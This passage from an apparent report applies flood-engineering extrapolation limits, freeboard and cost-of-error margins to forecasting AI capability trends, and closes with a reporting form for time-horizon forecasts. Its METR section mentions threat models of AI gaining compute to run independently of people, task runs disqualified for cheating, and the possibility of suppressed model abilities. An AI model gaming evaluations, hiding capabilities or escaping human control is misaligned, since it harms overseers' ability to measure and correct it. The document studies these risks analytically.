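The international standard's limit for logarithmic extension, about 1.5 times the highest measured discharge, would have worked in the river example. The highest gauging there was 226 m³/s, so the limit is 339 m³/s. The river reaches that discharge at a stage of 3.83 metres, just below the top of its 4-metre banks. This is luck, because the rule doesn't take bank height into account. If the banks were 3.2 metres high, the same rule would let a hydrologist extend the curve past them, to a point where it underestimates the discharge by about 10 percent.

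At stations without a weir, Ramsbottom and Whitlow recommend extending the existing curve only to the top of the banks, and using the divided channel method or a hydraulic model above that. They also recommend first checking that the existing curve's standard error is below 10 percent at a weir built to the British Standard, 20 percent at other structures and 25 percent in a natural channel. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary.

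New Zealand's national standard, NEMS's *Rating Curves* (2016), sets no maximum distance for extending a curve, but it prohibits flows that are "a result of default computer algorithms for curve extension". It recommends comparing two or more methods where possible, and requires a review of all a station's old curves once someone has measured a rare flood. By contrast, the US National Weather Service's *Stage-Discharge Conversion for a Single Valued Rating Curve* (2004) describes forecasting software that extrapolates whenever a value lies outside the curve.

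The World Meteorological Organization's *Manual on Stream Gauging* sets no numerical limit either. In it, Sauer uses a slope-conveyance method to extend a curve for the Klamath River in California from a stage of 9 metres to 20, and puts the likely error at 5 percent. Sauer warns that conditions on the Klamath were ideal and that the example may mislead, because almost no natural channel is long, straight and uniform enough to keep a constant slope at high stages.

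Refusing to extrapolate also causes problems. Many rating curves in Colorado stop at the highest measured discharge, according to Denver's flood control district (UDFCD, 2015). During the floods of September 2013, the gauge on Saint Vrain Creek at Lyons kept recording the water level, but its curve did not extend high enough to convert the peak into a discharge. Lilienthal (2026), a USGS hydrologist, prefers direct measurements, then indirect ones, and uses desk methods to extend a curve when neither is available.

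A fixed ratio such as 1.5 would be far too strict for scaling laws, since developers have made accurate forecasts at several hundred times the compute of their largest test run. The bank-top rule is a better model. A developer could extend a scaling law until a known condition changes, such as when new text runs out, and require separate evidence beyond that point.

### Years of data for a given return period

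The Bureau of Reclamation, which owns about 370 dams and dikes in the western United States, publishes the most explicit limits on extrapolating to rare floods. A table in its *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019) gives the rarest flood that hydrologists can credibly estimate from each kind of data.

| Data | Typical limit | Limit in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records at the site | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 200 |
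| Flow records from the region | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rainfall records from the region | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flow records and ancient flood deposits at the site | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Regional flow records and flood deposits | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Several regional data sets combined | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Records at a single site are often 50 to 100 years long, so the limit in the first row is roughly twice the length of the record. The limits depend on the type and length of the data because, as the Bureau of Reclamation puts it, extrapolations far beyond the data "cannot be verified". The limits also assume stationarity.

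Staying within the limit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The Ahr's 100-year flood, estimated from 74 annual peaks, was within the typical limit for a single site, yet adding five historical floods to the data raised the estimate by 39 percent. Engineers also need estimates for floods rarer than the limits allow. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the bureau's dam assessments use probabilities from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100 million a year. The rarest of those floods is a thousand times rarer than the bureau's own best-case limit.

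Britain's Flood Estimation Handbook originally recommended pooling records that total at least five times the return period, which hydrologists call the 5T rule. A 100-year flood therefore needed 500 station-years. If the years were independent, that pool would contain five 100-year floods on average and have less than a 1 percent chance of containing none. The factor of five is a compromise, because each station added to the pool tends to resemble the target river less than the ones before it. Longer records reduce the number of stations needed. UKCEH (2025), the research centre that maintains the British methods, has updated them with records typically 19 years longer. Reaching 500 station-years takes 17 stations with 30 years each, but only 11 with 49 years each.

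By the same rule, an AI developer would need five million realistic test prompts to estimate a failure rate of one in a million.

### Freeboard

Engineers usually build a dike higher than the calculated water level of the design flood. The extra height, called freeboard, allows for waves, debris, settling of the dike and errors in the calculation. Under US flood insurance rules, a levee counts as protection only if its crest is at least three feet (0.91 metres) above the 100-year flood level, with another foot near bridges.

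Suppose engineers take the faulty estimate of 716 m³/s from the river example as their design flood and build levees downstream, where the channel and floodplain have the same shape. A correct hydraulic calculation gives a water level of 5.34 metres for that flow. The real flood is 967 m³/s and reaches 6 metres. Three feet of freeboard brings the levee to 6.25 metres, so it holds the flood with 25 centimetres to spare.

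Here three feet of freeboard increases the river's capacity by half. If the river ran between vertical walls with no floodplain, the same three feet would add only about a quarter. Engineers who add a standard height therefore don't know how large an error it covers until they convert that height into discharge.

### The probable maximum flood

For dams whose failure would kill many people, engineers have traditionally designed for the probable maximum flood. The Bureau of Reclamation defines it as the runoff from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions considered reasonably possible in a catchment. The estimate depends mainly on the probable maximum precipitation, the greatest depth of rain thought to be physically possible there. If a dam can pass this flood safely, engineers typically don't study further whether its spillway is large enough.

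Planners on the lower Mississippi built a comparable worst case from real storms. They increased the rain of January 1937 by 10 percent, added a storm from 1950, and moved one from 1938 about 90 miles north and rotated it. They then assumed that the storms arrived three days apart. Even with real storms as the starting point, someone had to decide that 10 percent was enough.

The main objection to upper bounds such as the probable maximum flood is that no observation can confirm a maximum, and competent engineers reach different answers because the method requires judgement. FERC's *Engineering Guidelines* (2020), from the US regulator of hydroelectric dams, treat the probable maximum flood as one outcome among a nearly infinite number, and recommend a curve that gives the probability of floods of every size.

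Defenders of the probable maximum can reply that nobody can verify the far end of that curve either. In a table in Water Power Magazine, three methods put the return period of the May 1920 flood on the River Lud in eastern England at 19,000, 33,000 and 675,000 years. Statistical curves sometimes give floods larger than the probable maximum. The Bureau of Reclamation attributes this to uncertainty and inconsistency among methods, and uses the probable maximum as a cap. The cap at least reflects information about weather and terrain that the flood record lacks.

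*Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, a 2024 report by a committee of the US National Academies, recommended that probable maximum precipitation no longer be defined as a physical maximum. The new definition is a depth of rain with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a stated climate period, which the committee proposed eventually estimating from detailed climate simulations. This answers part of the objection, because engineers would have to admit that a larger storm is possible and say how unlikely they think it is, but such a small probability would be no easier to check.

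### Why unequal losses justify a margin

How much margin to add depends on the costs of overestimating and underestimating. Suppose engineers think the capacity a river will need is equally likely to be 600, 700, 800, 900 or 1,000 m³/s. Each 100 m³/s of capacity above 600 costs €3 million to build. The table gives the expected total cost, in millions of euros, for three levels of damage per 100 m³/s of shortfall.

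| Capacity built | Damage of 6 | Damage of 10 | Damage of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m³/s | 12.0 | 20 | 60 |
| 700 m³/s | 10.2 | 15 | 39 |
| 800 m³/s (median) | **9.6** | 12 | 24 |
| 900 m³/s | 10.2 | **11** | 15 |
| 1,000 m³/s | 12.0 | 12 | **12** |

Building for the median is cheapest only when the damage from a shortfall is twice the construction cost, because the net loss from building too little then equals the loss from building too much. Engineers should keep adding capacity until the chance of needing more falls to the construction cost divided by the damage. If the construction cost is 3 and the damage is 30, that chance is 10 percent.

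The calculation changes if engineers can raise the dike later. In the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, new sea dikes have a crest wide enough to take another layer. Suppose a wider base costs €0.5 million and later additions cost €4 million per 100 m³/s instead of €3 million. If engineers learn the true requirement before the flood arrives, starting at 800 m³/s has an expected cost of €8.9 million, less than any option in the middle column. If the flood comes first, they have paid for the wider base and still suffer the damage.

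AI developers have a similar choice. They can release a model to a few users and widen access as evidence accumulates, and they can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. They can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so releasing the weights needs a larger margin from the start.

### METR's six-month bound

In November 2025, METR published an assessment of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that used a trend to bound the danger over the following six months. It considered two threats: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire and keep the computing resources it needs to run independently of people. The model's 50 percent time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

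METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models, each paired with a plausible current horizon. It extended each pair forward, starting 60 days before the measurement in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as its final bound.

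The 13-hour figure is five times the measured horizon. Uncertainty about the current horizon could account for a factor of more than two, and growth for the rest. Raising the figure to 20 hours adds another 49 percent, which works like freeboard. If horizons double every four months, this margin covers a little over two months of growth.

Some of METR's own checks would have used up that margin. Leaving out seven tasks that seemed faulty raised the measured horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, which would put the bound at about 17 hours if it rose in proportion. Also counting successes that METR had disqualified as cheating gave a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes and a proportional bound of about 26 hours. METR had good reason to reject the second figure, because it had reviewed those runs by hand and found the cheating unambiguous.

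The calculation allows for uncertainty about the growth rate but assumes that growth stays exponential. METR excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in compute, though it said it couldn't rule them out. It also relied, without verification, on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not suppressed the model's abilities and knew of no evidence contradicting the results. Outsiders can't examine the confidential information OpenAI gave METR that supported the 20-hour bound.

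The task suite could hardly have tested the bound, because even METR's hypothetical agent, which matched the best result of any model on every task, had a horizon of only about 10 hours. For direct evidence on longer tasks, METR tested versions of the model on two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. They failed all five attempts at each project. These results are useful, but two projects are a very small sample.

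METR still had to argue that a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous. Part of its argument doesn't depend on the trend. If checking and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, AI can't make that work ten times as fast while people check everything. Upstream dikes similarly limit the Rhine's flow at Lobith, but a developer can remove the limit on AI by checking less. METR also argued that agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks, and OpenAI's later internal data support this.

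By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. This suggests that the 13-hour bound was not especially cautious, although it doesn't test the bound, which applied to OpenAI's models and the older task suite. In November, public models reached 27 hours on newer tasks. METR's conclusion might still hold at that level, but it would need a new argument, because the old one covered only six months and horizons of up to 20 hours.

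### Choosing the size of a training run

The 97.5th percentile, the conventional upper end of a 95 percent interval, would be the right choice in the cost table if the damage from a shortfall were 40 times the construction cost. That ratio may be far too low for an evaluator worried about losing control of an AI system.

A developer deciding how large a model to train has much less reason to add a margin. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with twice or half the best number of parameters for its compute budget has about 3 percent more excess loss. Either mistake is equivalent to wasting about 16 percent of the compute, so the developer should aim for the middle of the forecast. If anything, it should choose a slightly smaller model, because a larger one costs more every time someone uses it.

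A developer who started from the right model size and followed Kaplan's law through a thousandfold increase in compute would still waste more than half of its budget. But that loss can't exceed the cost of the run, and the developer can stop early if the model performs worse than forecast.

### A reporting form for AI extrapolations

Readers can judge an extrapolation more easily if the forecaster states how far it extends beyond the data, what the competing extrapolations are, and what would lead the forecaster to abandon it. The form below does this for a six-month forecast of time horizons. It assumes that horizon estimates on the new tasks can be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, as they can on the old tasks.

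| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity forecast | Longest 50 percent horizon of any public model on METR's November 2026 tasks, in May 2027 |
| Last observation | 27 hours, November 2026 |
| Extrapolation distance | 6 months, and up to 3.3 times the longest horizon measured |
| Rival curves | Doubling every 7 months: 49 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months: 86 hours. Starting at 3.6 months, with each doubling 10 percent quicker than the last: 90 hours |
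| Range | 49 to 90 hours across the curves, or 24 to 180 with error in the starting value |
| Expected changes in conditions | Slower growth in chip supply, less room to expand reinforcement learning, more research done by AI |
| Backtest | From March 2025, the 7-month trend gave 7 hours for November 2026, too low by a factor of almost 4. The 3.6-month trend has no forward test yet |
| Revise if | A model exceeds 96 hours by February 2027, no model exceeds 27 hours by May, or new tasks change the horizons of models tested on both sets by more than half |

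The 96-hour trigger is twice the 3.6-month trend's value for February, so measurement error alone would be unlikely to explain a higher result.

An evaluator setting a safety bound should start from 180 hours and add a margin for curves not on the list. Someone planning a budget could use a figure between 49 and 90 hours. Over six months, error in the starting value widens the range more than the choice of curve does. For November 2029, the same three curves give about 950 hours, 28,000 hours and infinity.
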